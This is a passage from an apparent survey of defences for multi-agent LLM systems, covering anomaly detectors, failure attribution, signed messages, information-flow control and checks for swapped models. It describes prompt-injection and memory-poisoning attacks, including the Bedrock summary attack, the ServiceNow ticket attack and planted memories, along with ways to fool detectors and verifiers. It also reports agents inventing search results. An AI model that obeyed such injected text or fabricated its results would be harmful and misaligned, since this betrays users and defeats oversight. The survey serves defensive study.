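The paper reports 84.2, which is the average of five scores. The researchers divided the episodes into five parts, or folds, and tested on each after training on the other four. The two error rates pool all the episodes instead, so unequal folds and rounding can easily produce a difference of 0.1.

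The gap can be much larger when the detector does badly. For the 32-billion-parameter model CWM, the pooled error rates give a score of 29.0, but the paper reports 39.0. At least one fold must have had a negative score, which the formula raised to zero before averaging. Even for Mistral-7B, scores varied widely across folds, with two at 100 and one at 60.8.

On 9,216 episodes with unfamiliar tools, the Mistral-7B version's score fell to 56.9. It accepted 2.4% of malicious calls, fewer than before, but rejected 25.5% of normal ones. Logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, scored 50.3 on the same episodes using word counts from the same kind of summary. None of the other five language models scored above 44.8, so VISTA-Guard's advantage on unfamiliar tools depends on using Mistral-7B.

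Existing defences did far worse than VISTA-Guard on TRUST-BENCH itself. ToolShield and GuardAgent accepted every malicious call, while GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, rejected about 80% of normal calls. However, unlike VISTA-Guard, these defences had not been trained on this kind of attack.

#### Malicious tools that behave too well

VISTA-Guard may have learned a peculiarity of the benchmark. Its summary of the exploratory calls includes a risk score that goes down by 0.30 for each warning and by 0.25 for each wrong identifier. Yan and colleagues had these errors lower the score because, in the training data, real imperfections were more typical of honest tools, and malicious tools could look too clean. An attacker who knew this could have a tool produce a few harmless errors to lower its score.

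The tests didn't include an attacker who knew about the detector. In the closest experiment, a language model rewrote the final calls to make them stealthier, and an early version of the detector then accepted 17% of malicious calls instead of 4%. In a later test with a different model, the rewritten attacks were easier to catch than the originals, apparently because the rewriting left recognisable traces. Asking a model for stealth in general is therefore a poor substitute for testing against an attacker who can query the detector and adjust.

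The detector also needs enough exploratory calls. In a test with GPT-5.4 as the judge, the detector blocked nothing with one or two exploratory calls. With three, it blocked 56% of malicious calls and 29% of normal ones. Exploratory calls take time, and some tools have no harmless way to rehearse an action.

### What a false-alarm rate means when corruption is rare

A false-alarm rate of 5% may sound low, but how many alarms are real depends on how common attacks are. If a share π of calls is malicious, and a detector catches a share d of them while rejecting a share f of normal calls, the share of alarms that are real is

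πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

VISTA-Guard with Mistral-7B rejects 95.8% of malicious calls and 5% of normal ones. If 1 call in 1,000 is malicious, then out of 100,000 calls it rejects about 96 of the 100 malicious ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 normal ones. Only 1.9% of the calls it rejects, or about 1 in 53, are malicious.

If half of the calls were malicious, 95% of the alarms would be real. If only 1 call in 1,000 were malicious, just 0.4% of the alarms would be real at the error rates for unfamiliar tools. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be real at that frequency.

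The 1 in 1,000 figure is an assumption, and attacks could be much more common for a system that fraudsters target. The penalty score can't reflect how common attacks are, because it measures each type of error as a share of its own class.

A detector with many false alarms can still be worthwhile if each alarm is easy to resolve. A company might be willing to make 53 phone calls to prevent one large fraudulent payment. But if the detector cancels the payments instead of prompting phone calls, 52 genuine suppliers go unpaid. People who keep seeing false alarms may also start approving everything.

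### Looking for the agent that differs from the rest

Another family of detectors compares agents with one another. *G-Safeguard* (2025) treats a conversation as a graph, with agents as points and links that carry their messages. A graph neural network, which describes each point partly in terms of its neighbours, labels agents as normal or compromised. The defence then cuts the links that carry messages from compromised agents.

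G-Safeguard learns from labelled examples of attacks, which a company may not have. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, therefore trained a detector on normal conversations alone. It works in four steps:

1. A language model turns each agent's response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. A small network combines this list with the average of the neighbours' lists and the average for the whole group, which gives a description zᵢ of agent i.
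3. During training, the researchers add random noise to some of the lists to imitate compromised agents, and the network learns to keep the normal agents' descriptions close together.
4. In use, each agent receives a score for how little it resembles the group.

For a group of N agents, the score is

sᵢ = −(1/N) Σⱼ sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)

where sim measures how similar two descriptions are. The higher the score, the more the agent differs from the others.

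A detector that scores agents by how much they differ from one another works only if most of them are uncorrupted. If every agent has read the same forged letter, those that accept it resemble one another, and one that rejects it may get the highest score. The detector may also miss an agent that repeats a false account number in a normal business report, since its output differs from an honest agent's by only a few digits.

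#### Tests that reveal the number of attackers

In the tests, exactly three agents were compromised, and BlindGuard always flagged the three with the highest scores, so the number of attackers was built into its rule. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up as eight agents with three attacks. In a group of eight with no attacker, the same rule would cut off three honest agents every time.

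Miao and colleagues report how well each detector ranks compromised agents above normal ones, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is a perfect ranking. G-Safeguard scored 94% to 100%, and BlindGuard scored 60% to 94%. But when G-Safeguard was trained on prompt injection and tested on poisoned memories, it scored only 60% to 64%, while BlindGuard scored 73% to 79%. G-Safeguard's high scores therefore depended on training on the same kind of attack.

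*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) introduces XG-Guard, which also learns from normal conversations but scores individual words as well as whole responses. Its ranking scores were 87% to almost 100%, again with the rule of flagging three agents. The words it highlighted included "should be accepted as accurate" and "find the personal details", which are obvious signs of manipulation and help explain its success. The forged letter and the sub-agent's summary contain no similar phrases.

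Some independent evidence suggests that these detectors work outside their original tests. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) rebuilt two of them for a recommendation system in which agents represent users and items. G-Safeguard reduced contamination among the user agents in every case, and BlindGuard reduced it moderately in most cases.

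#### Checking a message before delivery

Cutting off an agent may be too late if its message has already led to a payment. Shi and colleagues' detector, SAIGuard, estimates the effect of a message before any agent receives it. A graph neural network simulates how the message would change the state of each agent and of the whole group. A second network, trained on normal conversations, reconstructs those states, and a large error suggests that the message is unusual.

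The threshold for an alarm comes from the errors on normal conversations:

threshold = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

MAD is the median distance of the errors from their median, so a few extreme values hardly affect it. SAIGuard raises an alarm if the error for any agent, or for the group as a whole, exceeds its threshold. It then blocks the message or prompts the sender to rewrite it. Unlike BlindGuard, it doesn't require knowing how many attackers there are.

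Shi and colleagues compared the detectors on four kinds of attack, using GPT-4o-mini for the agents.

| Detector | Attack success, average | Attack success, poisoned memory | Task accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 51.2% | 63.8% |
| BlindGuard | 20.3% | 39.8% | 76.1% |
| G-Safeguard | 17.4% | 39.7% | 79.5% |
| XG-Guard | 16.5% | 39.0% | 80.1% |
| SAIGuard | 5.4% | 3.4% | 89.8% |

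Much of SAIGuard's lead comes from tests with poisoned memory, where the older detectors did far worse than in their own papers. XG-Guard's paper also took its poisoned-memory attack from PoisonRAG, a method for planting false data. It reports that the detector cut the share of agents behaving wrongly from about 22% to 4%. In the comparison by Shi and colleagues, the detector cut attack success only from 51% to 39%. The two tests may have differed in conversation length or in how success was counted. Either way, the ranking of the detectors seems to depend quite heavily on the set-up.

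In the test on poisoned memory, SAIGuard caught 99.0% of attacks, and 98.4% of its alarms were real. If three in eight of the messages were attacks, these figures imply that it flagged about 1% of harmless messages. At the same rates, if 1 message in 1,000 were an attack, only about 1 alarm in 11 would be real.

Most of the attacks in these tests came from existing collections, so they weren't designed to get past the detector being tested. A detector trained on a fixed set of conversations can also become out of date. *OpenEvoShield* (2026) makes this criticism of G-Safeguard and of GUARDIAN, which tracks the graph over time and flags agents that it can't reconstruct well.

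Newer methods are also designed to distinguish the original attacker from the agents it has misled. According to *OpenEvoShield*, INFA-GUARD replaces attackers but only corrects the outputs of agents they have infected. *PropGuard* (2026) traces harmful influence back to its source so that it can let harmless messages through. In the payment example, this would mean correcting the sub-agent's summary and removing the letter instead of blocking the sub-agent.

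### Reading a model's internal state

Graph detectors usually assume that agents speak in rounds, but in many real systems each agent acts whenever its work is ready. In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a detector called AcMAS that doesn't need the graph. It uses the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it writes.

AcMAS takes the activations from the model's last layer at the end of each response, as a list h. Beforehand, it scales the lists from many normal responses to the same length and averages them to get a prototype μ. The distance of a new response from the prototype is

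δ = 1 − (h/‖h‖) · μ

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The distance is small when h points in nearly the same direction as μ, and AcMAS flags the agent if it exceeds a threshold.

Xu and colleagues report F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only when a detector catches most attacks and most of its alarms are real. AcMAS averaged 0.94 when agents spoke in rounds and 0.93 when they acted at irregular times, while the graph detectors averaged 0.72 and 0.38. If attacks were rarer than in the test, a smaller share of alarms would be real, so F1 would be lower.

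AcMAS also tries to repair a flagged agent instead of isolating it. It moves the agent's activations, h, part of the way back towards the prototype, μ, by replacing h with h + λ(μ − h), where λ sets the size of the correction. With this repair, groups completed 97% of their tasks, compared with 83% for methods that isolate agents, and attacks succeeded 3% of the time.

AcMAS needs access to the model's activations, which companies that sell models as a service don't normally provide. It also looks for unusual processing, but a sub-agent that faithfully summarises a forged letter may process it normally, so I expect AcMAS to do much better against hidden instructions than against plausible false facts.

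The main results don't cover an attacker who tunes messages to keep the activations near the prototype. When agents speak in rounds, AcMAS can also update the prototype after each round, using the agents it judged normal. The old prototype keeps a weight of 0.7, which limits the effect of a single mistake, but a patient attacker might still shift the prototype gradually.

*To trust or not to trust* (2025) describes another method, A-Trust, which judges whether a message is trustworthy from patterns in a model's attention, the mechanism by which the model gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others. According to the paper, A-Trust works best on obvious faults, such as clear factual errors or irrelevant content, and may mistake subtle, well-written attacks for honest messages. Making it more sensitive can catch more of these attacks, but it also suppresses more honest messages.

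### Finding where an error began

Who&When is a benchmark for identifying which step caused a group of agents to fail. It contains records of failed runs in which annotators have marked the decisive mistake and the agent that made it. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the decisive mistake as the earliest step whose error causes the failure. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which a method identifies that step. Agent accuracy, the share in which it identifies the responsible agent, is usually higher because a method can pick the right agent but the wrong step.

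*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that the first methods tested on Who&When had step accuracies of 25.5% and 8.8% on its two parts. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results so far for a method without access to the correct answer. The method named the exact step in 55.2% of the algorithm-generated runs and 29.3% of the hand-crafted ones. Two earlier methods had matched its result on the hand-crafted runs.

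In this method, a model first turns the log into a graph. Each point summarises what an agent received and produced, and a link shows that a later step reused something from an earlier one. A second model starts from a suspicious point and works backwards. It blames an earlier step instead only if it can confirm from the original log that the error came from there.

| Method and model | Exact step, algorithm-generated | Right agent, algorithm-generated | Exact step, hand-crafted | Right agent, hand-crafted |
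|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once, Claude Opus 5 | 46.4% | 67.2% | 22.4% | 50.0% |
| CHIEF, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.6% | 68.8% | 29.3% | 72.4% |
| Adaptive graph, Claude Opus 5 | 55.2% | 71.2% | 29.3% | 63.8% |

Opus 5 reached 46.4% accuracy just by reading the log, so much of the progress since the first methods seems to come from better models. Weaker models gained far more from a clearer layout. When Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, without changing the text, Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 20.6% to 48.4%. Part of the difficulty may therefore be keeping track of a long log.

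The differences between the leading methods are small. The algorithm-generated part has about 125 runs, so the improvement over the previous record, 51.6%, amounts to four or five runs. The percentages for the hand-crafted part are consistent with a set of 58 runs, of which the best methods solved 17.

Finding the approximate location of a mistake can still save an investigator time. On the algorithm-generated runs, the method pointed to a step within three steps of the marked mistake 84% of the time. That range spans up to seven steps, which could be much of a short log.

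Some of the accuracy may not reflect an understanding of the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* identifies the position of the marked step as the main confound. If mistakes tend to occur at a particular point in the log, a method can score well by guessing that point, so the paper measures how much a method improves on that guess. The tests can also reveal the answer in other ways. *BLADE* (2026), which uses a later version of the benchmark, had to remove data that showed where the researchers had inserted the errors.

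Smaller models trained for the task can also do well. *ASCon* (2026) reports a step accuracy of 63.9% and an agent accuracy of 81.6% on its main test, but these aren't comparable with the figures above because the test used different data.

It isn't always clear that a failure has a single first mistake. In the payment example, an annotator could blame the sub-agent for leaving out the warning signs or the orchestrator for paying without a second source. If an attacker had replaced the sub-agent's message on its way to the orchestrator, the log might wrongly list the sub-agent as the author of the false report.

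Tracing methods also start from a run already known to have failed. Every run in the benchmark contains a mistake and the method only has to locate it, so there is no false-alarm rate in the usual sense. A method that must always name a step would still attribute a mistake to one of the agents if it were given the log of a successful payment.

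## Guarantees from checking where an output came from

A detector estimates whether a message is false. Other defences establish narrower facts, such as which agent wrote the message, what that agent had read, or which model ran. In the payment example, they could prove that the sub-agent wrote the report and that an outside letter may have influenced it. A fixed rule could then prevent text from outside letters from determining the account, however convincing the letter was. Some of these guarantees are exact, whereas a detector always has an error rate, but none of them establishes who owns the account.

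### Signed messages and single-use tokens

A digital signature is a code that the sender computes from a message and a secret key. If someone changes one digit of an account number on the way, the code no longer matches and the recipient can reject the message. Signatures would stop an attacker who rewrites messages in transit, and they make impersonating an agent much harder.

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) describes a scheme in which each signed message contains a hash, or short fingerprint, of the one before it. An auditor can then detect whether anyone has changed, reordered or removed a message, and can attribute each step to the agent that signed it. Each message also lists the agents allowed to work on the task, so an agent in the middle can't extend the list without being detected. This record would be much more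 reliable than an ordinary log for tracing a failure.

But a correctly signed message can still be false, as the sub-agent's report was. The record would show where the false account number came in, but only after the money had gone.

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested signatures in a pipeline of four agents. A supervisor passes each task to a researcher, which gathers information. A validator then approves or rejects the action, and an executor carries out approved actions on a database of 1,000 email records. The executor works in a sandbox that logs every change. The correct response to 24 of the 60 test tasks was to refuse.

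With the defences on, the executor makes two checks before acting. It must have a signed token from the validator, which can be used only once and for one task, and a separate program must confirm that a written policy permits the action. That program doesn't use the documents the agents have read, so a persuasive document can't influence it.

In the first attack, the experimenters replaced the validator with a routine that forged approvals. They call this memory poisoning, although it is closer to compromising an agent. Every unsafe action went ahead without the checks, but none did with both checks in place, even though the routine still approved everything.

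This attacker also had the signing secret, so the forged tokens were valid. The token check alone did no better than having no defence, while the policy check alone stopped every unsafe action. A valid signature shows that someone with the signing secret approved an action, not that the action is allowed. Safin and colleagues didn't test an attacker without the secret, which is where the token should help most.

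In the second attack, the researcher retrieved a document containing a fake approval. This never led to an unsafe action, even without the checks, because the validator flagged the approval as suspicious. But the validator also rejected 49% of the legitimate tasks. Adding an agent that removed fake approvals from the researcher's summaries reduced this to 7%. The validator then approved about 4% of the unsafe tasks, but the executor's checks stopped them. The fake approvals were easy to spot, so subtler ones would probably give worse results.

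The perfect containment is largely a result of the experiment's design. The main policy came from the same labels that the researchers used to score the results. They also wrote a second policy without using the labels, but it matched the labels on all 60 tasks. The experiment shows that the executor follows its policy, but not how hard it is to write a good policy. A rule letting the orchestrator pay the timber supplier would allow the fraudulent payment. A rule letting it pay only into accounts confirmed by phone would block the payment, but someone would have to make the calls.

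*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes limits on what agents may do when they delegate work. In 14 of the 18 failures of these limits that it analyses, the attacker's action was of the same type as the user's task, and a rule about types of action can't distinguish, for example, a fraudulent payment from a genuine one.

### Labels that follow untrusted text

Rules can also depend on what influenced an action. In information-flow control, every piece of data has a label, such as trusted or untrusted, and anything an agent produces gets the least trusted label among its inputs. For the sub-agent's summary,

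label(summary) = label(request) ⊔ label(letter)

where ⊔ picks the less trusted of the two. The employee's request is trusted and the letter isn't, so the summary is untrusted. If a rule requires a trusted account number for payments, the software blocks the payment or asks a person to approve it. Ordinary software keeps track of the labels, so nothing written in the letter can change them.

The summary must inherit the letter's label even though a trusted sub-agent wrote it. The letter could have affected any word of the summary, and there is no reliable way to trace which ones. If summaries were trusted by default, an attacker could make any text trusted by getting an agent to summarise it.

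A label also survives when a sub-agent leaves the warning signs out of its summary, as weaker sub-agents often did in the experiment with forged archive records. But the software has to store the label with the text, or the label can disappear between sessions, as it did in the memory experiments.

Applied strictly, this method soon makes an agent useless, because everything the agent does after reading one untrusted email is untrusted. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, reduce the problem by dividing the work between two models. As *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains, one model plans and calls tools without reading untrusted data directly, while a second, quarantined model reads that data but can't call tools.

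Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, illustrate FIDES with a user who wants a summary of three emails sent to a colleague:

1. The planner fetches the emails, and the software stores their text in a variable. The planner sees only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise the variable, and the software stores the summary in a second variable.
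3. The planner sends the second variable to the colleague.

An instruction hidden in an email can't change who receives the agent's summary, because the planner chose the recipient without seeing the email. It could still make the quarantined model write an empty or false summary, as Costa and colleagues acknowledge. A stricter rule could require the message itself to be trusted, but then the agent couldn't send summaries of untrusted emails.

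Some tasks require the planner to use information from the text. In CaMeL, the plan can't depend on what the tools return. FIDES lets the planner open a variable, but the planner's context then becomes untrusted, which restricts what it can do next. A FIDES policy can also make an exception for a yes-or-no answer, because one bit of information is too little to carry a hidden instruction. The answer can still be false, though. If the planner checks with the quarantined model whether the new account is genuine, and the letter misleads that model into answering "yes", the answer is enough for the fraud to succeed.

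#### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted prompt injections. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack.

| Kind of task | No flow control | Labels and rules only | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
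| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Without flow control, 152 attacks succeeded, but none did with FIDES or with labels and rules alone. The researchers reached zero after reviewing the benchmark's verdicts by hand, and they didn't count attacks that changed only the text of an answer and not the agent's actions. Those attacks could matter a great deal to a downstream model that relies on the answer.

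Many of the lost banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says. FIDES blocks the resulting transaction because the file is untrusted, which is what it should do with the forged letter. Other failures came from GPT-4o mishandling variables. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that FIDES and CaMeL reduce task completion by up to 30%, although some of the losses in their table are larger. They argue that such comparisons are unfair because real agents without flow control usually ask a person to approve every important action. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks without needing approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for PRUDENTIA, their successor to FIDES. PRUDENTIA did better than FIDES mainly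 because its planner knows the rules in advance and can plan around them.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a document, which changes its label to trusted. An agent working through a ten-item to-do list from an email then needs one approval instead of ten. But a busy employee might endorse the forged letter, and the labels would then no longer protect the payment.

Flow control adds less when the rest of the design already blocks most attacks. *SPA* (2026), which plans first and checks the labels afterwards, allowed only 4 successful attacks in 949 runs without flow control. Adding flow control stopped those four but lowered task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the four attacks, all in banking, could have done.

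#### How labels spread through a group

Labels spread between agents much as false claims do. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated five agents that pass on restrictive labels as they work through tasks of 20 tool calls. When four of the calls introduced such a label, the share of restricted calls was about 5 percentage points higher in a star network than in an ideal arrangement for the task, and about 3 points higher in a ring. In a star, the hub picks up the label of everything it forwards. A full mesh had no more restricted calls than the ideal arrangement, because its agents send data directly to whoever needs it.

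This result is awkward for designers because a full mesh also gives a false claim the most routes to spread through. Using more agents reduced the share of restricted calls, but the number of links to monitor in a mesh grows with the square of the number of agents. The simulation used no language model and counted restricted calls, not failed tasks. Even the ideal arrangement left many calls restricted, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that practical systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

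#### Where the tracking fails

Labels give a guarantee only if the software tracks every influence on a value. *The LLMbda Calculus* gives an example in which CaMeL misses one. Suppose a program sets "approved" to yes, then changes it to no if an untrusted letter contains a warning. If there is no warning, the second step never runs, so "approved" keeps its trusted label even though its value depended on the letter.

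*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES on 40 scenarios in which data influenced a later action indirectly, through the agent's decisions. FIDES missed 23 of them. It also raised false alarms in 94 of 140 scenarios in which the data had no influence. The proof by Costa and colleagues covers only direct flows, so the misses don't contradict it, and a system that treats every input as if it matters can be expected to raise many false alarms. In the same scenarios, the paper's own tracker, NeuroTaint, missed 3 and raised 1 false alarm. But it raised a false alarm in all 14 cases in a separate group, where texts overlapped only in topic.

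### Checking that the promised model ran

Signatures and labels don't reveal whether the hosting company ran a cheaper model than promised or added its own instructions to the prompt. In principle, a host could supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the right computation. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) estimates that for a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters, one such method would take about 23 days to produce the proof and 18 days to check it.

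Running the model again and comparing the answers is much faster, but two untampered runs can differ. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and graphics chips don't always add numbers in the same order. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model, with random choice switched off, gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs. A verifier therefore has to distinguish harmless variation from a real change.

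#### Fingerprints of the computation

TOPLOC checks where an output came from using a fingerprint of the model's activations. After every 32 tokens, the host records the 128 largest activations in the last layer, because rounding affects large values less than small ones. It encodes them as a polynomial that takes up 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token. The verifier then runs the model the host promised to use over the finished text in a single pass, which is much faster than generating the text token by token, and compares the two sets of activations.

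Across different chips and software, runs with the claimed model and prompt had at most 28 substantial mismatches among the 128 values. Changing the prompt, for example by adding an instruction to praise tacos, produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125. The main threshold was 38, so the method made no errors in these tests. Ong and colleagues warn that smaller changes, such as light fine-tuning or slightly lower numerical precision, would be harder to detect.

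*INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports using TOPLOC to check text that untrusted computers generated during a model's training. Checking the text was up to 100 times faster than generating it, and the verifier could save more time by checking only a random sample of batches. The computers' owners didn't know which batches it would check, and the system penalised invalid batches.

A fingerprint shows only that the promised model could have processed the text. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, a dishonest host could write any text, run the correct model over it to get the right activations, and pass the check. The host could therefore change the account number in a report without being caught.

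#### Replaying the random choices

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of words as well. To choose the next token, a model gives each candidate i a score ℓᵢ. The software then adds random noise gᵢ, scaled by a temperature setting T, and picks the candidate with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T gᵢ

If the host and the verifier start from the same random seed, they get the same noise, so they should nearly always pick the same token. The verifier measures

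δ = z(verifier's token) − z(host's token)

which is zero when the tokens match. More than 98% of tokens matched in honest runs. The verifier averages δ over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is too high.

The table shows how well this worked for the model Qwen3-30B. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The scores count only thresholds with at most 1% false alarms.

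| What the host changed | After 300 tokens | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored the model's weights in 4 bits | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored working data in 8 bits | 0.587 | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| Raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The abstract reports near-perfect detection of the 4-bit change within 300 tokens, but that figure includes thresholds with more false alarms. The small temperature change was undetectable because the honest runs came from different kinds of chip, and harmless differences between those runs hid it. When the host and verifier used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

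Token-DiFR adds no overhead for the host, and a verifier can check a small random sample of answers. Sampling works for a lasting change, which affects every answer, but not for a single forgery. If the verifier checks 1% of reports, it has at most a 1% chance of checking the one with the false account number. Even if it checks that report, one altered digit would barely affect an average over thousands of tokens.

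The verifier also needs the model's weights, so outsiders can use the method only on open models. For other models, the developer would have to do the checking. If the correct model summarizes a forged letter, its false summary will still pass the check.

#### Bugs and hardware faults

These checks can also catch accidents. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that stopped its models from choosing the most likely tokens. It went unnoticed for weeks, and some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. In a simulated bug, the software picked 1% of tokens at random from the model's top candidates. Averaging δ didn't always reveal this, but giving more weight to rare, large gaps did.

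A failing chip can flip a bit in a weight or an intermediate result, and the same checks could in principle catch this. The tests covered software bugs but not hardware faults, so they provide no detection rate for hardware faults. A permanent fault would resemble a lasting change to the model. If a single flip altered only one answer, the verifier would have to check that particular answer on a different machine to detect the error.

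### Testing for a swapped model from outside

A customer without the weights or the random seed can still compare the service's answers with answers from a trusted source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure how often two answers to the same prompt have the same token in the same position. Let k(a, b) be the number of matching positions, P the trusted answers and Q the service's answers. The distance between the two sets is

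average k within P + average k within Q − 2 × average k between P and Q

If the same model wrote both sets, answers match as often between the sets as within them, so the distance is close to zero. Random word choice doesn't distort the comparison because it affects both sets equally.

With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test typically detected compressed or watermarked models 77.4% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate. It did better when someone had replaced the model with a different one. Even when it compared only the characters of the answers, it detected every replacement except some between members of the Llama family, where the detection rate fell to about 75%.

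In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 each. Eleven gave answers detectably different from those of the published weights. If all 31 had matched the published weights, the test would have flagged one or two by chance, so most of the differences were probably real. The differences didn't necessarily involve dishonesty or cause harm. When Karvonen and colleagues later audited five Llama services, two of those that differed most were using an older prompt format.

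*AgentProv* (2026) tests agents by comparing their choices of tool instead of their wording. It gives the service a fixed set of situations, records how often the service picks each option, and adds up the squared differences from the reference model's frequencies. This may be more relevant to a company whose agents make payments, since a replacement model could write similar prose but call different tools. But like the comparison of wording, it measures a service's usual behaviour, so a host that altered one payment report in ten thousand would almost certainly pass.

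## What has been observed in deployed systems

Researchers built, copied or isolated nearly all the systems described so far. There is much less evidence from systems in ordinary use, and most of it does not show real harm. The main examples, starting with those furthest from harm, are failures in recorded benchmark runs, demonstrations on commercial products, an invented package name that agents seem to have tried to install, companies' attempts to plant recommendations, services that alter models' answers, and a tampered software release.

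### Failures in recorded benchmark runs

Before attacking their ten-agent pipeline, Bappy and colleagues looked for weaknesses in the step-by-step records of 147 agent runs, in which human annotators had already marked 836 errors. Bappy and colleagues kept an error if it met three conditions: an attacker could provoke it with injected text or signals, it occurred at the same point in several runs, and it affected the run beyond the point where it began. All three conditions held for 452 errors in 108 runs.

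| Name of the weakness | Example from the records | Errors | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | An agent reported the findings of a search that it never ran | 154 | 102 |
| Consensus poisoning | An orchestrator planned four searches, ran none and answered from "the literature" | 110 | 78 |
| Plan hijacking | After one failed search, an agent settled on an answer and skipped five planned steps | 57 | 56 |
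| Agent substitution | Agents repeated failed tool calls without checking what had answered | 131 | 77 |

These were all ordinary failures. The names describe what an attacker might do, but in the first example nobody had injected anything and the agent made up a result. The researchers used their own judgement to decide whether an attacker could have provoked the same error, and they ran their later attacks on a different pipeline.

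The records in *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) come from agents run on two benchmarks: GAIA, a set of questions that require research, and SWE-bench Lite, a set of bugs in real software. The agents used o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old models. For the software tasks, the researchers also limited the length of outputs and forced the agent to explore, in order to introduce errors. The error counts therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents fail in deployment, and Bappy and colleagues overstate when they call the records "production traces".

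The evidence for agent substitution is especially weak. Bappy and colleagues reported it in 84% of the SWE-bench runs and 44% of the GAIA runs, but each SWE-bench run used a single agent, so there was no second agent to impersonate.

Every run also had a perfect security score, a rating from TRAIL's annotation rubric that covers unsafe code and harmful access. Bappy and colleagues take these scores as confirmation that existing automated tools can't detect these weaknesses. But nobody attacked these runs, so the scores don't show that a security tool missed an attack. The rating is also narrow enough that a run can get full marks for security while one agent passes an invented search result to the next.

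### Demonstrations on commercial products

In October 2025, researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used a web page to corrupt the memory of an agent on Amazon's Bedrock platform. At the end of each session, Bedrock has a model summarise the conversation, and it adds the summary to the agent's instructions in later sessions. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* describes an attack on a simple travel assistant:

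1. The user asks the assistant to read a page about national parks, which also contains text that people can't see.
2. The assistant answers normally, because the hidden text targets the model that will write the summary.
3. Fake markers make part of the hidden text look like instructions to that model instead of part of the conversation, so the summary includes the attacker's commands.
4. In a later session, the assistant follows the commands and sends the user's conversation history to the attacker's server.

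The summary moved text from an outside web page into the agent's own instructions, where the agent had good reason to trust it. Developers can set Bedrock to keep such summaries for up to a year.

Amazon replied that customers could easily reduce the risk by turning on Bedrock's Guardrails with the policy against prompt attacks. Unit 42 agrees that the attack doesn't exploit a vulnerability in Bedrock itself. The researchers had left Guardrails off, so their demonstration doesn't show how well that policy would have worked.

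The second demonstration involved Now Assist, a set of agents that ServiceNow sells for handling IT requests and other company records. By default, these agents can find one another and request help. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni (2025) set up a user who could create tickets but couldn't read other people's. This user's ticket contained instructions for any agent reading it to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into the user's ticket, and to find another agent if it couldn't do the copying itself.

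When an administrator had an agent process the ticket, that agent recruited a more powerful one, which copied the confidential text to where Costello's user could read it. The agents ran with the administrator's rights, and ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and to email records to outsiders.

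ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. He partly agrees. The Hacker News (2025) quotes him as saying that the problem "isn't a bug in the AI" but the expected result of certain default settings. The attacks worked only when agents could use their tools without supervision, so requiring a person to approve powerful actions would greatly reduce the risk. AppOmni has a reason to publicise such attacks because it sells a product that monitors for them, but customers can change these settings without buying it.

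Both attacks relied on instructions, but a third demonstration, by the security company Forcepoint, planted something closer to the claim in the forged letter. According to IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?*, hidden text on a web page led a travel assistant to remember a fake booking provider as trustworthy and recommend it later. Such attacks can also work on consumer products. *Hidden in Memory* reports planting a chosen memory in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT and the same number on Claude.

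### An invented package name

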